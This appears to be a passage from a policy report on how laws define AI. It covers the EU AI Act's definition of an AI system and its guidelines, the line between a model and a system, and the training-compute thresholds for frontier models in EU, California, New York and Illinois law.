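The rule gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements. Two days before the deadline, under the Trump administration, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. It cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries the rule had put in a second tier, but did not claim that the definition of model weights was wrong or out of date. The control on weights therefore never had much practical effect, and its withdrawal is little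 evidence of how well the wording would have lasted.

The announcement did not delete the rule's text. On 11 August 2026 the Bureau's general definitions still contained a cross-reference from "Model Weights" to entry 4E091. This could easily mislead an exporter, because nothing in the definition shows that the Bureau told its staff to ignore the rule it came from. The end date of 0D521, by contrast, is printed beside the entry. The cross-reference does not prove that 4E091 is still in the regulations, still less that the Bureau would enforce it.

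## The European Union's AI Act: from a list of techniques to a general description

The European Union's AI Act also began with a list of techniques, though a much broader one than the list in the US rule on satellite pictures. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the act in April 2021. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected Parliament each rewrote the definition of an "AI system" before the three institutions agreed on a final text, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The final definition is a general description, and the drafters moved most of the listed techniques into the act's preamble.

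### The annex of 2021

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in an annex and could generate outputs such as "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people had set. Like Nevada's first definition, this one was based partly on technology and partly on function.

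The European Commission listed three groups of techniques in the annex. The first was machine learning of every kind, including deep learning. The second was "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", such as expert systems. The third covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising an estimate as new data arrive), and search and optimisation methods.

The Commission said the definition aimed to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", even though it relied on a list of techniques. The Commission included the list for legal certainty and planned to keep it current by amending the annex, without a new law. But it could add only techniques similar to those already listed, so a completely new kind of AI might still have needed legislation.

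In practice the annex would probably have stayed up to date, because it named the whole field of machine learning. Diffusion models, vision transformers, chatbots and the agents built on them all belong to that field, so the Commission would not have had to add anything to cover them. The US rule on satellite pictures, by contrast, had named a single type of network.

The annex's main weakness was that it covered too much. Read literally, the definition included a route planner that searches for and recommends the shortest path, and a shop's stock program that predicts next week's sales from an average of past weeks, though few people would call either AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the proposal, records that stakeholders and experts wanted the definition revised. In comments circulated in the Council of the EU's *Artificial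 Intelligence Act* (2021), Italy raised the opposite concern, that the word "software" could miss AI built entirely in hardware, like the neural computers on the export lists.

The Council narrowed the definition in its position of 6 December 2022. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) explains that it kept machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and so dropped the statistical group. The Council wanted criteria clear enough to tell AI from "simpler software systems", according to its explanation in Futurium's *Council of EU*. Under the new text, an AI system also had to have "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). The Commission would still have been able to specify what counted as a logic- and knowledge-based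 approach.

In June 2023, Parliament dropped the list entirely and took most of its wording from the OECD, including "varying levels of autonomy" and "machine-based system", which also addressed Italy's objection. Parliament did not adopt the Council's verb "infers", but the final text restored it.

### What the OECD changed in November 2023

The OECD's 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives. OECD members approved a revision in November 2023 to keep the definition relevant and technically sound, according to OECD (2024).

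The revision replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". In a collection of commentaries by Custis, Walker and colleagues, the computer scientist Christine Custis suggests that the old phrase had become awkward because human influence on a model's objectives is sometimes indirect. Developers may have AI models guide another model's training, under general principles that people have written. A model can also pick up aims that nobody wrote down from its training data.

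The OECD also added "content" to the outputs. The 2019 list was limited to predictions, recommendations and decisions, and an essay by a chatbot is not obviously any of these. A 2020 US statute copied the list, and Nathan Walker argues in the same collection that it still covers generative AI because generation relies on prediction. He is probably right, since a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The EU's drafters did not need this argument, because the Commission's 2021 text already included "content", more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

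The other main change was the verb. Under the new definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" outputs rather than just making them. The OECD and the EU influenced each other. The Council had used "infers" eleven months before the OECD did, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) quotes the OECD's stated wish to "support broad alignment" with definitions then under discussion in the EU and elsewhere. The EU's negotiators then adopted nearly all of the OECD's new sentence.

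Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, writes in the collection by Custis and colleagues that the revision's changes are "striking and problematic" and use machine-learning terms in confusing ways. The history of the word "infers" in the EU supports her criticism.

### The final definition, element by element

The definition in Article 3(1) of the act has seven elements, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain one by one. Most of these elements exclude very few systems.

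An AI system must be "machine-based", a term the Commission interprets as covering hardware and software, quantum computers, and even biological systems that can compute. The system must also operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which rules out only systems that people control manually throughout. A program that waits for someone to type in data is autonomous enough if it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may keep learning while in use. The word "may" makes this optional, so a system that stops learning once released still qualifies.

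The objectives can be explicit, such as a score that the developer tells the system to maximise, or implicit in the training data. The Commission distinguishes them from the system's intended purpose. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work. The remaining elements, apart from "infers", concern outputs, which must be things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A robot arm meets this last condition, as does software that changes what appears on a screen.

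The definition therefore separates AI from other software mainly by the word "infers". In machine learning, "inference" usually means running a finished model to get an answer. International standards define it more broadly, as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. The Commission accepts both meanings but adds that "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the building phase, when developers use AI techniques to give the system its way of producing outputs. An engineer who reads the word in its usual technical sense would examine how the system runs instead of how it was built.

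Recital 12 in the preamble names two groups of techniques that count, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The Council kept the same two groups in 2022. The recital introduces them with the word "include", so a court could accept a technique that the recital does not mention. That makes the final wording more open to new methods than the 2021 annex was. But the recital also says that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

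### Four systems, tried on the definition

A loan office might use a spreadsheet formula that rejects any applicant who earns less than €20,000. Recital 12 excludes this formula from the Act's definition of an AI system because a person chose the rule and the computer only applies it. The Commission also classifies standard spreadsheets without AI features as basic data processing.

An expert system is harder to classify when people wrote all its rules too. The Commission still counts expert systems as AI because they draw conclusions by combining encoded facts and rules. In a simple case, the distinction depends on which software someone used to implement the rules. Someone could put ten rules about who qualifies for a benefit into a chain of spreadsheet formulas or into expert-system software, and every claimant would get the same decision, but only the expert-system version would clearly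 count as AI.

The guidelines are not consistent about this either. The Commission calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a "prominent example" of AI, and later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Both statements can be true, but the Commission does not explain how a manufacturer would tell the two kinds apart.

Logistic regression causes the most trouble. It is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability that something will happen. A lender might estimate an applicant's chance of default as

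p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + cy)),

where x is the applicant's income and y the number of missed payments. A computer chooses a, b and c so that the formula fits past loans as closely as possible. Nobody writes the rule by hand, so on a natural reading of Article 3(1) and recital 12 this is AI. The lender could then paste the finished formula into a spreadsheet. It would look much like one that a manager had made up, but its numbers would have come from data.

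The Commission seems to disagree. It excludes systems used to improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It is unclear whether this excludes only software that speeds up such methods, as the heading above the sentence suggests, or regression itself. The Commission then explains that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, which points towards the wider exclusion.

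A chatbot would easily have met every version of the AI Act's definition of AI since 2021, because its language model learned from data and it generates content.

| Version | Spreadsheet formula (hand-written) | Logistic regression for credit | Hand-written expert system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Council, 2022 | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
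| Article 3(1) with recital 12 | Not covered | Covered on a natural reading | Probably covered | Covered |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Not covered | Unclear | Covered | Covered |

### The age test in the Commission's guidelines

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved the guidelines in draft four days later and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Commission warns against applying the definition "mechanically" and says no complete list of the systems it covers or excludes is possible.

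The weakest part of the guidelines is a test based on age. The European Commission treats use "in consolidated manner for many years" as one sign that a system is only basic data processing. This comes close to writing the AI effect into law, because a method could stop being AI once it had become familiar. A system's age is also a poor guide to how it affects people. Neural networks date back to the 1950s, and banks were using them to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. If long use were enough, some of them would also qualify for the exclusion.

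The act already had a separate transitional clause that favoured systems on the market before 2 August 2026, as the Commission notes beside the age test. The test in the guidelines concerns the age of the method, not the product, so a bank could train a new credit model in 2028 with a technique from the 1950s and argue that the model was not AI.

Some of the Commission's other exclusions are also hard to derive from Article 3(1). It excludes machine-learning models that approximate the behaviour of clouds inside a physics-based weather forecast, and models that predict traffic on a satellite network to allocate bandwidth. Both learn from data and produce predictions. The Commission's reason is that they improve the efficiency of established methods and do not adjust their decisions "in an intelligent way", which reopens the question the definition was supposed to settle. It also excludes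 a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula, which is essentially how Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Yet the guidelines elsewhere list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques.

Without exclusions like these, an ordinary forecasting tool might have to be assessed against the act's definition simply because someone fitted a line to data. But the Commission could have relied on the rest of the act to avoid burdening such tools. It says that the "vast majority" of AI systems will have no duties under the act, because the duties depend mainly on what a system is for. Weather models and chess programs would mostly have had none even without the exclusions.

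Credit scoring is different because the act lists it as a high-risk use. If logistic regression is outside the definition, a lender that uses it avoids the act's requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, while a competitor that uses a neural network must meet them. The definition would then be under-inclusive by the act's own purpose, since wrongly refusing a loan harms the applicant just as much whichever method the lender uses. This gap was still only potential when the Commission issued the guidelines, because the high-risk requirements were not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest. A court could also reject the wide reading.

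Other critics blame the definition more than the guidelines. According to Sun and colleagues, Tomić and Štimac argued in 2025 that Article 3(1) describes a concept without giving regulators enough to apply it. They suggest looking for a decision model, data and an interface, which every AI system should have. The Commission's difficulties with regression support their complaint. Removing the annex spared legislators from maintaining a list, but somebody still had to decide which techniques counted. Under the 2021 plan, the Commission would have decided this through formal amendments, which Parliament and the Council could have blocked. It now uses guidelines, which it can change more quickly but courts can ignore.

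### Products with no particular purpose

The 2021 proposal had a bigger gap in how it classified systems by risk, which had little to do with its definition of AI. Whether a system counted as high-risk depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose was on a list of uses such as hiring. The European Commission could add uses, but only within the eight areas the list already covered.

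This approach suits a product sold for one job, such as a program that ranks job applicants, but it fits a language model badly. Suppose a company sells a model without naming any particular use, and one customer writes birthday cards with it while another builds a tool to rank job applicants. All the high-risk duties would have fallen on the customer with the ranking tool, because the model's developer did not intend a listed use. That customer would have been responsible even for the quality of training data that it had never seen and could not change.

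The proposal would still have regulated chatbots in part, by requiring that people be told when they were dealing with an AI system and that deepfakes carry labels. But its most demanding duties would not have applied to the company best placed to meet them. As with Nevada's driverless taxi, the main definition covered the product, and the problem came from a related term.

Governments noticed this before ChatGPT made it obvious. In May 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed a separate definition for systems that perform general tasks such as recognising images and speech, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. A September draft from the Council of the EU (2022) adapted the act's requirements to these systems. Both drafts still treated the products as systems, while Parliament's 2023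 text addressed the models underlying them. It called these foundation models, a term Stanford researchers had introduced in 2021.

The final act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Sun and colleagues quote the central test in Article 3(63): whether a model is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. The developer's duties now attach to the model itself, so they apply even when nobody can say what the model is for. Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this threshold.

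The legislators therefore closed the gap before the act became law, so no developer escaped a duty because of it. Their definition is based on function, but it is vague, because neither "competently" nor "a wide range" has an obvious limit. The new chapter also made the act depend on a distinction between a model and a system, which the 2021 proposal had not needed.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

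According to recital 97 of the act, a model is an essential part of an AI system but needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become one. The act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", and the European Commission left the difference between models and systems outside the scope of its guidelines on AI systems.

The omission is common. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and also searched regulations, technical standards and policy documents by hand. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, and 43 of an AI model, with some double-counting. Their review covers mostly English texts, but it includes the documents that influenced the EU most.

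The meaning of "model" had also changed. In older AI research, a model was a program's picture of the world. It might predict that food in a closed fridge would go off, and another part of the program would decide what to do about it. The OECD still used the word in roughly this way in 2019, when it described a model as a representation of the system's environment. By 2024 it described a model as the core component that makes inferences. The newer description fits a language model, which produces the answer itself and is not obviously a model *of* anything once its developer has trained it to be a helpful assistant. The OECD changed the definition partly because some AI systems had no model in the older sense.

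Company documents show the same uncertainty. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 in 2020 but has used "System Card" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, however, describes safety filters that belong to the product around the model.

Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models with an interface and whatever connects the parts.

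| Component | Part of the model, under the proposal? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| A small trained adapter attached to the weights | Yes |
| Standing instructions that the operator gives a chatbot | No |
| A database that the chatbot searches before answering | No |
| The setting that controls how random its answers are | No |
| A filter that blocks harmful answers | Sometimes, if it has trained parameters |

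Most of these answers are clear and easy to check, but the filter is an exception. Sun and colleagues say in one place that a filter with trained parameters can be part of a model, and elsewhere treat output filters as part of the system. A trained filter is perhaps best seen as a second, smaller model inside the same system, which their definition of a system allows.

The paper proposes a technology-based definition and accepts that this is narrower and less future-proof than the paper's general description of a model. It offers the general description as a guide for updating the definition, and expects the whole framework to work for at least five to ten years. In effect, it recommends putting a general description in the law and a technical test in guidance that officials can replace. The Commission's guidelines on AI systems use the same arrangement, though with a less precise test.

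The boundary between the model and the system matters more when different companies are responsible for each. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used in training. The order applied to the service, although the data had already shaped the model's weights. OpenAI controlled both, so the authority was at least dealing with a company that could change the weights, which would not have been the case if another company had run the service.

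A court can also assign responsibility without a statutory definition. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already produce sexual content. The court looked instead at how they had written the app's instructions and set its safety limits. Sun and colleagues say their definitions would lead to the same result. The case is therefore stronger evidence that courts can use the distinction than that the law needs their wording.

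The more serious problem in the EU concerns companies that modify someone else's model. A company that changes a general-purpose model enough may become the provider of a new one and take on a provider's duties. The Commission's separate guidance for providers of these models, issued in July 2025, suggests a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original. But as Sun and colleagues point out, a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safety guardrails. A company could do this and stay far below the threshold, while another that used a lot of compute to teach a model a new language might exceed it. The original developer would still have duties for the original model, and anyone who used the altered model for hiring or credit would still have duties for that system. But nobody would clearly have a model provider's duties for the version without guardrails.

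Specialised models may also fall outside both sets of rules. If a company publishes only the weights of a model that ranks CVs, it has not supplied a system, because the weights have no interface, and the model is not general-purpose. Whoever turns the model into a hiring tool takes on the high-risk duties. The act requires suppliers of components to give the makers of high-risk systems information, but it exempts most suppliers of free and open-source components. The maker of a hiring tool could therefore again be responsible for training data that it cannot inspect.

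The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, left the AI Act's definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" unchanged. Its changes to the Act were mainly meant to postpone the high-risk duties and reduce the burden on smaller firms. The only definitions it added were of small and medium-sized companies.

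## Compute thresholds: defining a frontier model by the size of its training run

The EU set its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations, and three US states chose 10^26 for their laws on "frontier models", a term for models at or near the highest capability of their time. Like the US control on model weights, these thresholds do not depend on the kind of neural network. They go out of date as engineers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

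### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for danger. Developers test for dangerous capabilities directly, but only once they have a model, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. By contrast, developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, because they have to book the chips months ahead. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake". That is true for the developer, which has the bills, but outsiders often have to estimate compute because many companies no longer publish the details.

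For the kind of neural network behind chatbots, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, most of them weights, and the tokens are the short pieces of text that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

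Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of the states' threshold of 10^26. The company would need to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens to reach the states' threshold.

Compute also used to be a good guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, more than sixty times as much, and GPT-4 was far more capable. Researchers had also found that a model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as compute grew. Fewer prediction errors do not necessarily make a model more dangerous, but in 2023 lawmakers had no better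 measure they could know in advance.

### The thresholds so far

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first of these thresholds. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No model on the market had yet used that many, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other rules kept the figure of 10^26, including the Commerce Department's short-lived control on model weights.

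The EU uses two compute thresholds. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it generates text, images or video, as Rijo reports. GPT-3 would be just over that threshold. Above 10^25 operations, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The legal test is whether the model's capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models, and the compute figure is only evidence of that. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

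California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has no such capability test. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report serious safety incidents. Only "large" developers, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

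New York's legislature first wrote a more elaborate definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, a double test like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. It also covered smaller models that a developer had made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, if the smaller model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how legislators replaced the whole definition with California's, almost word for word, in March 2026, so the original had little or no time to apply to anyone.

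Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law uses the same compute threshold and revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because companies with models this large will offer them in all three states.

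A federal law could replace that standard. The Great American AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in the House of Representatives at the end of August 2026, would adopt the same 10^26 threshold. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes what appears to be the same proposal. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

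| Rule | Line, in operations | Further condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Generates text, images or video | Guideline, July 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Developer can rebut | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | In force since January 2026 |
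| New York RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million; separate rule for distilled models | Replaced March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Extra duties for large developers | Discussion draft, August 2026 |

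### Which operations count

A compute threshold is less precise than it looks, because developers train a modern model in stages and the total depends on which stages a law includes. They start with a long run on general text, usually called pre-training. Then they fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training rewards successful attempts.

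California's law counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words. A company that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone. Cooley warns developers about this. The simple formula is less useful for reinforcement learning, because the model also writes a huge number of practice answers, and the computing for those presumably counts too.

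The EU's count is at least as broad. A recital in the AI Act counts the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples written by another model). The state laws do not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that generating it is a separate activity.

The cost test in New York's first version was narrower, counting only the "final training run", priced at the average published rate for cloud computing in the United States when training began. The law's coverage would therefore have depended on rental prices. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so the law would cover the model. If the rent fell to $1.40, the same run would cost about $97 million, and the law would not cover an identical model. Legislators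 improved the definition by removing the dollar test, even if they mainly wanted to match California.

The threshold is harder to apply to companies that modify someone else's model. Under California's wording, the count for a modified model seems to include the original run, so a firm that slightly adjusts a 10^26 model has produced another frontier model. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. The modifying firm has not done so, and probably has no duties. This spares ordinary businesses that customise a model for their own use, but also a firm that uses a little extra training to remove safety guardrails, much as the EU's one-third rule does. The phrase "intends to use" is more useful at the start of training, because a company planning a large enough run becomes a frontier developer as soon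 as the run begins.

### How compute and capability come apart

Better methods are the simplest way for training compute and capability to diverge. Engineers find cleaner data and more efficient designs, so reaching a given level of capability takes less computing each year. If the amount halves annually, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in one year takes 10^26 the next and about 1.3 × 10^25 after four years. A threshold set at more than 10^26 operations would stop covering it after the first year. The leading companies tend to use the savings to build still better models, so their newest ones stay above the threshold. The companies most likely to fall below it are those that reproduce the leaders' capabilities a few years later.

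In distillation, a developer has a large "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the computing, which helps developers who are behind catch up. Under the three state laws, the teacher's training run does not obviously count towards the student's total, because the student is a new model rather than a modification of the teacher. New York's original definition addressed this directly, but legislators dropped that provision when they copied California. In the EU, the recital on synthetic data counts the computing used to generate the teacher's answers, but it is unclear whether it also counts the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

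The Center for Data Innovation lists three other ways to make cheaper models that inherit a large model's abilities. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, pruning removes some of them, and sparse upcycling reuses them in a larger network that runs only partly at a time. Distillation is still the main gap in the state laws, because these three methods all start from the original model's weights. A court could easily treat them as modifications and include the original training run in the count.

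Capability can also come from computing done after training. A "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it often does better with more time. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use about 2 × 10^14 operations on a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first wrote 50,000 tokens of working. A user could also run the model a hundred times and keep the best answer. None of this changes the training total, so a model can stay on the same side of the threshold however long it works on an answer.

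The threshold can also miss specialised models. A system trained only on DNA sequences is not a foundation model under SB 53, because its data are not broad and its output is not general. The law would not cover it at any size, even if it could help someone design a virus. The 2023 executive order had a separate threshold for biological models, which would have covered a large system of this kind.

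### A capable model below the line

DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model whose low reported cost cast doubt on thresholds set in dollars, is also a good test of thresholds set in operations. DeepSeek reported that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the states'. A regulator who used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was above the EU's threshold.

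According to the research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of models and their training compute, GPT-4 was above 10^25 floating-point operations. On compute alone, the EU's presumption would apply to the original GPT-4 but not to DeepSeek-V3, which by the end of 2024 was clearly better at mathematics and coding.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made from V3 by reinforcement learning. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training at about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of what it reported for V3. Even if reinforcement learning is counted, as the states do, R1 would have been far below 10^26 operations.

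DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show that training compute can rank models wrongly. They are weaker evidence that anything dangerous escaped regulation. No state law on frontier models was in force when DeepSeek released them, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The 10^26 threshold would not have covered the leading American models of December 2024 either. By Epoch's estimates, the first model to pass it was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The state laws address risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, and nobody seems to have shown that V3 or R1 could contribute materially to one. A later model trained with as little compute might be able to, and the state laws would still not classify it as a frontier model.

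### From a handful of models to hundreds

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models as companies build larger data centres. By June 2025, Epoch had counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Rijo. Far fewer were above 10^26, but Epoch projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation was still citing these projections in August 2026.

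Epoch estimates each model's compute from known details of its size, training data or hardware, then extrapolates from past growth. Both steps involve guesswork, because developers often disclose too little for a firm estimate and growth could slow if chips, electricity or money run short. The projection for 2030 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The Center for Data Innovation concludes that a threshold lawmakers meant for a handful of systems will soon cover about 200. That probably overstates the burden, because the 33 models above 10^25 came from only 12 developers, and a company writes one risk framework for all its frontier models. Many of the 200 will presumably be successive versions from the same few companies. Developers with revenue below $500 million will also have lighter duties.

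Whether 200 models would be too many depends on what the law is for, and California's legislators gave SB 53 two aims that require opposite changes to the threshold. In one of the law's findings, they wanted to follow the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". On that view, the threshold should rise as the leading companies train larger models, or it will cover more and more models that are well behind. In another finding, they accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation might then be necessary. On that view, a model can still be dangerous after someone else has built a better one, and the threshold should fall over time because better methods let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less computing.

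### A first filter, and who can adjust it

Defenders of compute thresholds usually treat compute as an easy first filter, not as a measure of danger. The filter picks out a small number of models for closer study, and tests of those models then assess how dangerous they are. SB 53 partly works this way. It uses compute to decide which companies must look for danger, and it requires a large developer's risk framework to set out how the developer will decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

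This defence works better for false alarms than for misses. If a harmless model is above the threshold, the developer tests it, finds little and has wasted some effort. But the state laws have no later step that would cover a dangerous model below the threshold. California only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models below it.

Under the EU's rules, a developer above 10^25 can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as having systemic risk, using evidence such as its test results and number of users. DeepSeek-V3 could in principle have come under the stricter rules through such a designation. However, this means a developer below the line cannot be sure that it will stay outside the stricter rules.

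The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, though Parliament and the Council can block the change. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing the threshold.

In California, by contrast, only the legislature can change the figure. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider how early and how easily a company can tell whether the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. These criteria favour keeping some measure like compute. A definition based on test results might track danger more closely, but a company would not know whether the law applied until it had trained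 the model, and outsiders would find that hard to verify.

New York's new AI office must include any recommended changes in a yearly report starting in 2028. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed requires a similar report starting in 2029. Cooley notes that New York's regulator has broad power to make rules, but that power probably doesn't let it replace a number written into the statute. So all three states have someone to notice when the threshold is out of date, but changing it requires a new law. Unless they change it together, they will lose the common standard that companies now value.

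The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, to write a definition based on risky capabilities and update it regularly. This would respond directly to the DeepSeek problem, but it would depend on tests that are still disputed and give companies less warning about whether the law applies to them.

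### What the revenue test adds

The $500 million revenue test spares small companies the most expensive duties and is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it does not measure risk. A company with billions from investors and no product on sale could train the most capable model in the world and still not be a large frontier developer. It would have to publish basic facts about the model on release, but not a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Even a company with fast-growing sales does not qualify until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

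New York's first version would have handled this case better. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. (Cooley's summary adds a $5 million test for a single model, but the bill's definition does not include it.) A well-funded start-up with no sales would have met the spending test because it had to buy compute. When New York switched to a revenue test in 2026, it narrowed the law's coverage of companies that might build a powerful model before they have customers.

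California's yearly review also covers this test. The Department of Technology must consider whether "large frontier developer" still applies to "well-resourced" developers, a term that describes the companies legislators had in mind better than revenue alone does.

### The speed limits on exported computers

US officials have repeatedly had to raise similar thresholds, the speed limits in export controls on computers. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon, because it was faster than a limit then in force for some countries. The limit had come to cover too many machines only because ordinary computers had improved.

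By 2001 the main limit in *Category 4* of the US list was 6,500 million theoretical operations per second. But one control on related software still began at 2,000 million, probably an older limit that officials had not updated. A separate anti-terrorism control began at 6 million, which by then covered practically any computer on sale. That limit was not necessarily out of date, since it applied to trade with a few hostile governments and officials may have wanted it to be broad.

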